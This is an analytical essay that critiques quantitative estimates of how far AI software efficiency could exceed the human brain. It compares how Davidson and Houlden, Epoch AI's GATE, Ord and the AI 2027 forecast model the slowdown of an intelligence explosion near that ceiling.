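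Double counting would affect the low end too. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, improvements overlapped so much that together they produced only about two thirds of the expected gain in OOMs. If the seven improvements overlapped to the same degree, the range of 4 to 14 OOMs would become roughly 2.6 to 9.4. The new high end is close to the one Davidson and Houlden chose, but they didn't lower the low end.

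Multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest also exaggerates the spread, unless the errors all go the same way. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the mean is 8.9 OOMs, and 90% of the probability lies between about 6.6 and 11.3. This range is much narrower than 4 to 14, but its centre is almost 2 OOMs above the middle of the published range of 4 to 10. Nearly a quarter of the probability is above 10. Two thirds of the variance comes from one factor, the brain's shortage of data. Independence is doubtful, because the same people guessed most of the values. If they were too cautious about one, they may have been too cautious about all of them.

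A similar issue arises with the total distance. Davidson and Houlden treat every value between 6 and 16 OOMs as equally likely, which implies a 20% chance that the ceiling is less than 8 OOMs away. If the gap to human learning and the room above it were independent and each uniformly distributed over its own range, that chance would be about 8%, as would the chance of a ceiling more than 14 OOMs away. A flat distribution over the total doesn't follow from the two ranges, though it is a sensible way to express extra doubt.

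The numbers would be absurd as downward limits on training compute. Ten OOMs below 10^24 FLOP is 10^14 FLOP, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second, and nobody could train a human-level AI with that. Davidson and Houlden recognise this and say the downward limit could be much closer. But the gap between ASARA and human learning is a downward measure, so adding it to an upward one assumes that efficiency gains at the human level carry over to higher levels.

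### Treating the brain as an undertrained network

The largest factor, up to 100,000, rests on the idea that the brain is much too big for the amount of data it learns from. Under Chinchilla scaling, a language model should train on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat each synapse as a parameter and each second of life as one data point. A network with 10^14 parameters should then get 2 × 10^15 data points, or 63 million years of experience, which is two million times as much as the brain gets.

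How much computation a better balance would save depends on how size and data trade off. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who introduced Chinchilla scaling in 2022, fitted this formula to language models with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss for their data. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. For a "brain" with N = 10^14 and D = 10^9, the size penalty is 0.007 and the data penalty is 1.240. Almost all the avoidable loss comes from lack of data, so making this network larger would barely reduce the loss.

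A much smaller network can reach the same loss with more data. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so compute is lowest where the product of N and D is smallest, at about 250 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. The total is then 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The original network takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 47,000 times as much, so the reduction is 4.7 OOMs. This is close to the 4.5 OOMs that Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Davidson and Houlden, who had read more than 5 OOMs off a graph.

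The arithmetic is correct, but it equates an adult human with a very small language model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and took about 150 times as much computation to train as this model would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes GPT-2's output as grammatical but essentially meaningless. A person clearly learns something from 10^9 seconds of life that a Transformer doesn't learn from 10^9 tokens.

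It also conflicts with the other half of the estimate. If a Transformer could match a person after 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP of training, ASARA wouldn't need 10^28, almost 9 OOMs more. To apply the scaling law to the brain, we'd have to change the law's constants so that a person's predicted performance matches ASARA's, and the saving depends on which constants we change.

Suppose ASARA is a Transformer trained with 10^28 FLOP in the most efficient way. By the formula, its avoidable loss is 0.054. To do equally well, the brain would have to learn as much from each second of experience as a Transformer learns from about 120,000 tokens. That isn't unreasonable, since a second of sight, sound and movement contains much more information than a word fragment. But a brain that learned this quickly would no longer be severely short of data. The best balance would be a network with 2.6 trillion parameters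 that learns for about 165 years, and it would save only a factor of 7, slightly less than the lowest value in the published range.

Changing both constants, so that each synapse is also worth 1,000 parameters, gives a saving of about 4,600-fold. A brain may not follow a law of this form at all, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that its best balance could be completely different. They also have an independent reason to think that the brain gets too little data, which is that animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years. So a range from 10 to 100,000 may be a fair expression of ignorance. But the calculation that seems to support the upper half of that range does not, because it works only if people are worse than GPT-2.

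Setting this factor to 10 and leaving the other six alone reduces the high end from 14 OOMs to 10, the same value Davidson and Houlden cut it to. If the factors are independent, the mean falls from 8.9 to 6.9, close to the middle of their range of 4 to 10. Their final numbers may therefore be reasonable, partly by luck, even if their estimate of the largest factor isn't.

### Other estimates of the distance

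Forethought published other figures for the same distance in its March 2025 note on physical limits. It starts from a future "GPT-6" that takes 10^29 FLOP to train, assuming the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This GPT-6 is defined by its scale and is not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. The gap between the hypothetical GPT-6 and human learning is 5 OOMs. Adding the 4 to 10 OOMs from Davidson and Houlden's work gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought adds that gains other than training efficiency would raise this somewhat.

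Davidson and colleagues also start from 10^29 FLOP, but for an AI on a par with top human experts. They add about 7 OOMs above the brain to the gap of 5, for a total of about 12. The article's summary instead gives about 13, without explaining the difference, and equates this with about four jumps in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The totals of about 11, 12 and 13 OOMs aren't independent estimates, because they all use the same guess about how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. An error in that guess would make all of them wrong. Most of the difference between them comes from whether the starting system took 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP to train.

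In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious about how far software could exceed the brain's efficiency. They state that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do. A footnote derives this figure from the same hypothetical GPT-6, assuming it would be as capable as a human, rather than from measurements of existing models. They say only that the ceiling is probably far above the brain's efficiency, and that the best algorithms would be much more than 10 times as efficient as the brain at most tasks. Together, these figures imply a total of more than 6 orders of magnitude, but they give no upper bound.

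Cotra's 2020 report gives much lower limits. It uses six biological comparisons, called "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would have taken to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Each anchor has its own cap on how far better algorithms could reduce that amount by 2100. The table shows the caps and the weight Cotra gave each anchor. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

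| Anchor | Basis for the computation required | Weight | Cap on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation up to age 32 | 5% | 2 OOMs |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 15% | 2 OOMs |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% | 3 OOMs |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 20% | 4 OOMs |
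| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 3 OOMs |
| Evolution | All computation by our ancestors' neurons | 10% | 5 OOMs |

The weighted average of the caps is 3.2 OOMs, far below 6 to 16. Much of the difference arises because Cotra's caps apply to the computation needed for a fixed level of ability, where the limit should be closer, and describe how much progress to expect this century rather than what the best possible software could do. Even the lifetime anchor remains less efficient than the brain. Its median is about 10^28 FLOP, the same as Davidson and Houlden's assumption for ASARA, and the cap of 2 OOMs brings this down to 10^26, still a hundred times what a person needs. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought that a direct comparison with a human lifetime gave far too low a requirement, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

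The caps of 2 OOMs already look too low. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training algorithms have recently improved roughly 3× a year, which comes to 2.9 OOMs over six years. Some of this progress may depend on the growing scale of training runs, and gains at the level of GPT-2 may not carry over to transformative AI. Still, even a careful forecaster like Cotra can set a limit that progress seems to pass within a few years.

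### How well grounded the range is

Critics have focused on the estimates of how much more efficient than the brain software could become. One reader asked why better data should help by at most a factor of 300 instead of 3,000 or 3 million, and why better learning rules should help by a factor of 3 to 30. Known physical limits hardly constrain either number. The same reader worried that building equations and simulations on these guesses would make them look better supported than they are, and saw no evidence in the paper about the limits that determine how large an explosion could be.

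Davidson conceded much of this. He had interviewed people about how learning could improve beyond the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. The item for better learning rules was a catch-all for everything not listed elsewhere. He added it after a reviewer pointed out that there could be further fundamental improvements, because omitting them would have biased the estimate downwards. He agreed that this item was especially ungrounded and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulations. The current paper says that some factors could plausibly exceed their upper values.

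He argued that there was some evidence. The estimated gap between ASARA and human learning is one piece, and readers can check the reasoning behind several of the seven factors. The interviews are another, since they identified several large improvements on the brain and could have identified none. He also argued that a simple mathematical model with explicit inputs makes it easier to see what follows from a guess and to substitute a different one.

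This reply seems right that there is substantial room for improvement, though its case for how much is much weaker. A list of plausible gains is a reason to doubt that the brain is near the optimum, but it can't establish an upper limit. That would require a reason why larger gains are impossible, and none of the seven ranges comes with one.

The main argument for the upper limit is that larger gains would have no precedent in AI. Davidson and Houlden cite Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, with no examples of much bigger gains over any period. But that is a gain at a fixed level of ability, and gains in reaching higher levels could be larger. Davidson accepted that this weakens the argument.

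Gains have been larger in other fields. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, quotes a finding about commercial software for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem common in planning and logistics. On fixed hardware, the time that the best programs needed for a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Over those 21 years, the programs became almost 700,000 times faster, a gain of 5.8 OOMs. However, developers could optimise directly for a precisely defined set of problems, and Cotra expected progress towards transformative AI to be slower for that reason.

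A critic who found the original high end of the range believable gave a still larger example from hardware, where the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that early chips were much worse than what evolution had produced, whereas the 4 to 10 OOMs start from the brain. A better comparison might be the distance from the brain's energy efficiency to the physical limit. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that the best conventional chips could perform 3 × 10^19, almost 6 OOMs more. So evolution left the brain far below the physical limit on energy efficiency. It may have done better or worse at designing a learning algorithm, for which no such limit is known.

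Davidson has tried raising the upper limit on how far software efficiency could exceed the brain's from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, which mainly increases the probability of the most extreme intelligence explosions. He also thought that a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

The low end of the range is as questionable as the high end. Six of the seven factors have a minimum of 3, and these minimums together account for 2.9 of the 3.9 OOMs at the low end. Nothing rules out a factor of 1 for any of the six. If only two of them helped, each by a factor of 3, and more data added a factor of 10, the room for improvement beyond the brain would be about 2 OOMs. With the smallest gap between ASARA and human learning, the ceiling would then be 4 OOMs away instead of 6.

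## Writing the ceiling into the equations

Two models with the same ceiling can predict very different explosions, because the modeller also has to choose how progress slows on the way there. Growth might weaken from the first doubling, or continue at full speed until software is close to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's estimate that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement remain is compatible with either.

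### Why diminishing returns never stop growth

The semi-endogenous law, dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β), has no ceiling, even if β, the exponent for how quickly improvements get harder to find, is enormous. Suppose research input R stays constant and software starts at S = 1 with an initial growth rate of 100% a year. Then S = (1 + βt)^(1/β) after t years. With β = 0.25, software improves about 150-fold in ten years. With β = 10, the first doubling takes 102 years and the second about 105,000, but S still eventually passes every finite level.

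Ord regards this as a by-product of choosing a power law, since more flexible equations can easily level off. A modeller who uses a power law and wants progress to stop has to assume a ceiling, and the power law provides no basis for deciding where the ceiling should be or how growth should behave as progress approaches it.

### Returns that fall with every doubling

Davidson and Houlden add the stop through r, the returns to software research. Their simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time and updates two numbers:

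r_(i+1) = r_i − r_0/N

T_(i+1) = T_i × 2^(p(1/r_i − 1))

Here N is the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling, r_i is the value of r after i doublings, and T_i is how long the next doubling takes. The parameter p is the product λα from the growth law and measures how much extra AI labour speeds up progress. At the median value of 0.3, twice as much labour makes progress about 23% faster. In the first equation, r falls by the same amount at every doubling and reaches 0 at the ceiling.

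Suppose S can rise by 10 OOMs (about 33 doublings) and r starts at the median of 1.2. Then r falls by about 0.036 per doubling, or 0.12 per OOM. Doublings get slightly shorter at first, but r falls to 1 after five or six of them, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last.

The turning point follows from a short calculation. Let x be the share of the logarithmic distance that software has covered, so that x = 0.5 after 5 of 10 OOMs. Since r falls in a straight line from r0 to 0,

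r = r0(1 − x)

Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so acceleration ends at

x = 1 − 1/r0

For r0 = 1.2, that is one sixth of the way to the ceiling. For r0 = 2.4 it is 58% of the way, and for r0 = 3.6, the highest value in Davidson and Houlden's range, it is 72%. If r0 is 1 or less, progress never accelerates after the initial boost from automation. Acceleration lasts beyond the halfway point only if r0 is more than 2, which has a probability of about 27% in their distribution.

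The height of the ceiling affects how many OOMs the accelerating phase covers, even though it doesn't appear in this formula. With r0 = 1.2, that phase lasts 1 OOM if the ceiling is 6 OOMs away and 2.7 OOMs if it is 16 OOMs away. At the median distance of 11 OOMs, it ends after 1.8 OOMs, and progress slows down over the remaining 9.2.

The explosion doesn't gain much speed before it turns, either. If we treat the doublings as a continuous process, the growth rate after covering a share x of the distance is the starting rate multiplied by

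2^(pN(x + ln(1 − x)/r0))

With 10 orders of magnitude left before the ceiling, the growth rate peaks at only 11% above its starting value if r0 = 1.2, and at 4.5 times its starting value if r0 = 2.4.

Progress slows sharply near the ceiling. An r that started at 1.2 is down to 0.12 nine tenths of the way up, so one more doubling of software takes 1/0.12 = 8.3 doublings of cumulative research, or about 320 times all the research done up to that point. The AI workforce has grown enormously by then, but each doubling still takes 4.6 times as long as the last. If automation initially made progress eight times faster, the pace drops back to its pre-automation level after about 7 OOMs. A ceiling of 10 OOMs therefore doesn't produce 10 OOMs of explosive progress in this model, since the last three would take longer than at the pre-automation pace.

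We can also write the law in terms of β, since β = p/r. In this example β starts at 0.25, reaches 0.5 halfway to the ceiling and 2.5 nine tenths of the way there, and becomes infinite at the ceiling. A power law with a fixed β has no ceiling, so Davidson and Houlden in effect make β rise without limit.

All of these figures count the 10 OOMs in S itself. Davidson and Houlden measure the distance to the ceiling in years of overall AI progress, which gives more doublings. At their assumed rates, ten years of overall progress equal twenty years of software progress, or 80 doublings instead of 33. Acceleration still ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling, but the changes in speed are larger. Growth peaks at 28% above its starting rate, and by the halfway point it has fallen to 27% of the starting rate instead of 59%.

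### The same rule in the starting value

Davidson and Houlden also use the assumption of falling returns to set r0. They start from data on computer vision and, after several adjustments, estimate an r of about 1.7 for current software, but they expect r to be lower by the time AI can automate research. They assume software is about 10 OOMs from its limit, so r falls by 0.17 per OOM, and they expect roughly 3 OOMs of progress by 2030. This lowers r by 0.5 and gives their median r0 of 1.2.

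The distances in this calculation don't quite match the rest of the model. A limit 10 OOMs above current software would be only 7 OOMs above the software of 2030, but the median distance in the simulations is 11. In the version that starts before full automation, the median limit is 14 OOMs away. With that distance, 3 OOMs of progress would lower r only from 1.7 to 1.34. Acceleration would then last for a quarter of the remaining 11 OOMs (2.8 OOMs) instead of a sixth (1.8 OOMs).

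This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about r. But if returns hold up until software is close to its limit, there's no reason for the reduction, and r0 should be 1.7. A model that replaces the gradual law with a later slowdown should therefore also have a higher starting value, and both changes make the explosion larger.

### Ceilings in two models of the wider economy

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, applies a similar rule to the growth rate itself. It first calculates g, the rate at which software would grow without a ceiling, from the money spent on software research and the level that software has reached. It then multiplies g by the share of the logarithmic distance that is left:

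(dS/dt)/S = g × (log S_max − log S)/(log S_max − log S_0)

S_0 is the level of software at the start of the simulation and S_max is the ceiling. The fraction equals 1 − x, where x is the share of the distance from S_0 to S_max that software has already covered. Software therefore grows half as fast as it otherwise would when it is halfway to the ceiling, and a tenth as fast when it is nine tenths of the way there.

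This equation closely resembles Davidson and Houlden's law, since both include a factor of 1 − x, but the factor applies to different quantities. In Davidson and Houlden's law it lowers r, which determines how each doubling time compares with the one before, so its effect on speed compounds. In *GATE* it reduces the growth rate at each level once and doesn't accumulate. Growth near the ceiling is therefore slow in *GATE*, but much slower in Davidson and Houlden's model.

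*GATE* argues for a ceiling on the grounds that theory limits quantities such as energy efficiency and information processing, and that a fair number of standard algorithms already have the best running time theory allows. The paper lists known limits on computing, such as the speed of light and Landauer's limit, but most of them constrain hardware. The results on running times are more relevant to software, though, like Liu's count of optimal algorithms, they don't show how far AI training can improve. They support a ceiling, but not any particular value of S_max or the straight-line approach to it. S_max is a free parameter, so users can see what follows from different beliefs about the limit.

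The choice of a straight line also isn't forced on the model, because *GATE* handles another limit quite differently. Computers give off heat, and the Earth can get rid of only so much of it. If Q is the stock of computing power, the amount that people can actually use is

Q/(1 + Q/C_L)

where C_L is the most computation the planet can sustain. The paper puts C_L at 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year, the amount that chips of the highest efficiency possible with conventional technology could perform with 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives. When Q is a tenth of C_L, heat makes only 9% of it unusable. When Q is a thousandth, the loss is about 0.1%. This limit hardly matters until the stock of computing power is within an order of magnitude of it, whereas the software ceiling affects growth from the beginning.

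Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an older economic model that Open Philanthropy published in 2023, also has a software ceiling. It limits both software and the amount of computation a dollar can buy, and research becomes less productive as either one nears its limit, so this is one of the models with a gradual slowdown. The model's summary mentions the ceiling only in a footnote, which makes sense because Davidson mainly wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. His best guess was that this requires 4 OOMs more effective compute, part of which would come from cheaper chips and higher spending.

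In such a model, a software ceiling could still matter before full automation. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If software could improve by only 4 OOMs from 2020 levels, the training run would still need 10^32 FLOP of physical computation, and its date would depend mostly on how fast companies could buy more chips. With a ceiling of 8 OOMs, 10^28 FLOP could be enough. Davidson and Houlden's simulation can't show this effect because it starts after AI has automated research.

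Davidson thought there was about a 65% chance that full automation would be followed by a temporary phase in which AI improves software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. He expected total AI output to rise by several orders of magnitude during that phase.

### Damping that starts late

Ord takes his model of a ceiling from population growth. A population with plenty of food grows exponentially, so dA/dt = kA. Overcrowding adds a term that is tiny at first and later dominates:

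dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is an S-curve that levels off at K. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K), which depends on the ratio of A to K, not on the ratio of their logarithms. Nearly all of the slowdown therefore happens within the last factor of ten. If K is 10 OOMs above the starting point, damping has reduced the growth rate by only 0.001% after 5 OOMs and by 10% after 9.

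Ord suggests that growth faster than exponential might end in the same way. If dA/dt = f(A) describes the explosion without a limit, the damped version is

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Growth stops when f(A) equals K. In this version, K is therefore the speed the undamped explosion would have at the ceiling. To put the ceiling at a desired level of A, the modeller has to set K to the value of f(A) at that level.

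He also gives a more general form, dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), in which g starts near zero and rises to equal f at the ceiling. The damping g could represent a lack of remaining improvements, or the difficulty of managing an increasingly large and complicated system. This form is flexible enough to include *GATE*'s rule, with g(A) = x f(A). It guarantees that growth stops at some level, but it doesn't specify whether damping becomes noticeable after the first OOM or only in the last one.

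### Gradual and late slowing compared

The table shows software's growth rate as a multiple of its starting rate, with r0 = 1.2, p = 0.3 and a ceiling 10 OOMs above the starting level of S. Each row applies its rule to the same feedback loop, in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, to isolate the effect of the ceiling. *GATE*'s own simulations use research spending instead, so the third row isn't a forecast from that model. The Ord row uses the damped equation for faster-than-exponential growth.

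| Rule for the ceiling | After 1 OOM (10%) | After 5 OOMs (50%) | After 9 OOMs (90%) | Acceleration ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1.12 | 1.78 | 2.82 | Never |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.09 (r = 1.08) | 0.59 (r = 0.60) | 0.001 (r = 0.12) | 1.7 OOMs |
| *GATE*'s multiplier | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 1.3 OOMs |
| Ord's damping | 1.12 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 8.7 OOMs |

Halfway to the ceiling, software grows three times as fast with Ord's damping as with Davidson and Houlden's law. After 9 orders of magnitude of improvement, it grows thousands of times as fast. *GATE*'s multiplier ends the acceleration even earlier than Davidson and Houlden's law does, but growth then slows much more gradually. The date when progress stops accelerating is therefore a poor guide to how far it will go.

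The contrast remains if r0 is 2.4. Growth then peaks at 4.5 times its starting rate after 5.8 OOMs under Davidson and Houlden's law, and at about 36 times its starting rate after 9.2 OOMs with Ord's damping. The ceiling, the initial returns and the feedback loop are the same in both cases.

The choice of law also determines how much the assumed distance to the ceiling affects predictions for the early part of an explosion. Suppose that software has improved by 3 OOMs since full automation and that r0 was 1.2. Under Davidson and Houlden's law, growth is then 17% above its starting rate if the ceiling is 16 OOMs away, but 28% below if it is 6 OOMs away. With Ord's damping, it is about 41% above in both cases. An error in the estimated distance therefore distorts the whole forecast under a gradual law, including the first few months, but affects only how the explosion ends if the slowdown comes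 late.

A gradual law can produce abrupt changes in calendar time. When Davidson and Houlden run their model with r0 = 2.4, software improves so quickly that r soon collapses. With r0 = 0.6, software approaches the ceiling slowly and r stays nearly constant for years. A plot of r against time could therefore make high returns look fragile and low returns look stable, even though r falls by the same share of its initial value per OOM in both runs.

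### What evidence could decide between them

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen much sooner, for instance if many orders of magnitude of improvement require huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run. Or they might stay near their current level until software is within an order of magnitude of its limit. Because these possibilities differ so much, the law is better understood as a compromise than as an estimate.

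They do mention one reason to expect a gradual decline. Returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, so if software comes to resemble an average field as it matures, r will fall long before progress reaches a hard limit. But we can't infer from this how low r will go, and an average field isn't necessarily near a ceiling.

Suppose the distance to the ceiling consists of 33 ideas, each of which doubles the efficiency of software. If researchers find ideas at random, and half as often when half as many remain, the growth rate falls in proportion to 1 − x, which is *GATE*'s rule. If they find the easy ideas first and the last ones are extremely hard, growth slows more severely, as in Davidson and Houlden's law. If each idea leads directly to the next and takes the same effort, growth continues at full speed until the ideas run out.

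Logistic damping is harder to justify if progress comes from searching a limited stock of ideas. One OOM below the ceiling, researchers have found about 30 of the 33 ideas, yet damping has slowed progress by only about a tenth. This late slowdown makes sense for a population, because a herd at a tenth of its maximum size eats only a tenth of the available food. Software doesn't use up anything in proportion to its efficiency. Ord offers the logistic equation as an analogy, not a measured law, and it probably puts the slowdown too late for this kind of search. The equation might better describe strain from growing complexity, if complexity rises in proportion to capability.

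The history of ordinary algorithms gives mixed evidence. Sherry and Thompson found that a typical problem saw only one or two major improvements after its first algorithm, and by Liu's count most of the best algorithms now match a proven lower bound. So one improvement can bring a problem's best algorithm to its limit, with no gradual slowdown beforehand. But AI software has many parts, including the network's architecture, training method and data. If these parts reach their limits at different times, overall progress slows gradually even though progress on each part stops suddenly. If they all have similar room for improvement and advance together, the slowdown comes late.

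The most direct test would be to measure whether r is already falling. On a graph of the logarithm of software efficiency against the logarithm of cumulative research effort, the slope is r. The line should be straight for now if the slowdown comes late, but should already bend downwards under Davidson and Houlden's law. However, they estimate that 3 OOMs of progress would lower r only from 1.7 to 1.2, and their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Existing measurements are far too imprecise to detect such a change. A bend could also have other causes, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or a poor measure of research effort.

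Even good measurements would describe only the part of the curve that software has already covered. Ord argues that infinite growth depends on how the equation behaves at every level of A, so returns over a limited range can't establish whether an explosion will happen without strong assumptions about the equation's form. The same problem applies to ceilings. A falling r would be evidence against a late slowdown, but a constant r would be compatible with a ceiling 2 OOMs away or 20 OOMs away.

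## Checking what AI 2027 assumes about the ceiling

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027, and its AIs then improve their own software so quickly that they surpass the best humans at every cognitive task nine months later. The forecast behind the scenario is a milestone model, which estimates the time between named levels of capability. It doesn't track software efficiency, though that much improvement seems to require a high ceiling.

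Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind AI 2027 in *Takeoff Forecast*. Lifland later said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, that the forecast helped to place the milestones in the story but mostly served to explain the team's reasoning. The dates in the story differ slightly from the forecast's medians because changing the speed of the takeoff in a finished scenario would have been a lot of work.

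### Milestones, years and multipliers

In the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimate how long three further steps would take if training compute stopped growing. For each step, they first estimate how long human researchers would need without AI's help (the human-only years). They then estimate a progress multiplier for each milestone, which is how much faster software improves with an AI at that milestone than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without.

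| Milestone | Human-only years to the next one: median (80% interval) | Progress multiplier | Median date (80% interval) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 (1.5 to 10), but a 15% chance of 0 | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
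| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

A superhuman coder can do the coding of a company's best engineer, and a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of its best researcher, including deciding which experiments to run. Both work 30 times as fast as the human they match, and the company can run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers. The higher milestones depend on the gap between the median expert and the best one. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one, measured on a logarithmic scale. ASI has a similar lead in every cognitive task, compared with the best and median professionals in the whole field.

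In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They consider such judgment unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecast the same month.

### How a century fits into a year

Dividing the human-only years by the multiplier gives the calendar time. The multiplier rises during each step, so neither its starting value nor its final value is the right divisor. For the last step, 95 years divided by 250 is about four and a half months, and 95 divided by 2,000 is 17 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially between the two values. If the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each further percent of the step, the average divisor is

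ln(m₂/m₁) / (1/m₁ − 1/m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the step. This formula reproduces their median durations.

| Step | Median human-only years | Average multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 10 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 64 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 | 594 | 1.9 months |

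The first median is 3.4 years instead of 4 because of the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do all of AI research. The three durations add up to just under ten months, so counting from March 2027 gives a date around the start of 2028. The forecast's median date for ASI is a few months later, in April 2028. Each step could take far longer than its median but can't take less than zero time, so the median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians.

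Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the upper end of the calendar time for the second step, which is probably a misprint. By the same division, 380 human-only years at an average multiplier of 64 take about 6 calendar years. Only the lower figure fits their date interval for the superintelligent AI researcher, which ends in 2034.

### Where the numbers come from

The estimate for the first step combines four possibilities. Apart from the 15% chance that no further work is needed, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that the missing skills only require new training environments, which would take human engineers about 2 years. They give a 30% chance that training those skills also takes much more compute, so that algorithms must first become more efficient, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem. They estimate that either of these last two cases would take about 5 years.

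The second estimate uses a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people will have done about 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. Getting from there to a superhuman AI researcher takes another 5 years of research, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25. That raises the cumulative total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The step to the next milestone is twice as large in terms of ability, so the total has to rise by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years. That step therefore takes 33.75 − 15 = 18.75 years of research, which rounds to 19.

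This calculation is very sensitive to the first guess. If reaching a superhuman AI researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the total would have to double twice more, from 20 to 80, and the step would take 60 years. If reaching one took 25 years, the step would take almost 400 years.

For the last step, AI 2027 estimates that the gap is 1.5 times as large as the one before, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5, and applies the same formula. The median inputs give 80 years, and the full simulation gives a median of 95. The result can approach a million years without an extreme guess for any single input. For example, if the first guess is 25 years instead of 5, and the final gap is 3 times as large as the one before, the last step takes nearly 800,000 years.

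The multipliers come from lists of possible time savings and from small surveys. For the superhuman coder, the savings multiply to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5. For the superhuman AI researcher, a similar list gives 417, which they reject because it feels too high. They settle on 25 because two survey-based methods give 26 and 24.

The multiplier of 250 depends on research taste, the skill of choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median one. The median answer was about 6 times, of which taste accounted for a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median,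 and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. For ASI, they multiply by another 8.

### Testing for a hidden ceiling

The simulation has no variable for the level of software, so software improvements can't run out. The number of human-only years needed to reach ASI varies between runs and can be enormous, but it is always finite, so every simulated explosion reaches ASI eventually, even if it takes millennia. The simulation therefore excludes the possibility that software can't reach ASI on the available chips.

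The median path requires ASI to be possible on 2027 hardware with no more training compute than the superhuman coder needed. It therefore assumes that any ceiling is at ASI or higher, even though the model doesn't include one.

The path also requires progress to keep accelerating. The durations of the steps are better evidence of this than the multiplier's rise from 5 to 2,000. That rise alone doesn't prove acceleration, because the multiplier compares AI with unaided humans, who would themselves slow down as ideas became harder to find. The last step makes about 1.5 times as much progress as the one before in roughly half the time, so progress is nearly three times as fast.

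The minimum distance from ASI to the ceiling depends on how progress slows as software approaches the ceiling. Under Davidson and Houlden's law, acceleration ends once software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the logarithmic distance to the ceiling, where r₀ is the starting value of r, the returns to software research. If progress is still accelerating when AI reaches ASI, ASI must come before that point. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median value for r is about 4, so ASI can be at most three quarters of the way to the ceiling. With an r₀ of 2 it can be at most halfway, and with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 it can be at most a sixth of the way. In that last case, the ceiling would have to be at least six times as many OOMs away as ASI.

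A ceiling that slows progress only at the very end, as in Ord's damped equation, could lie just beyond ASI. The forecast is compatible with either version because it doesn't cover software progress after the last milestone.

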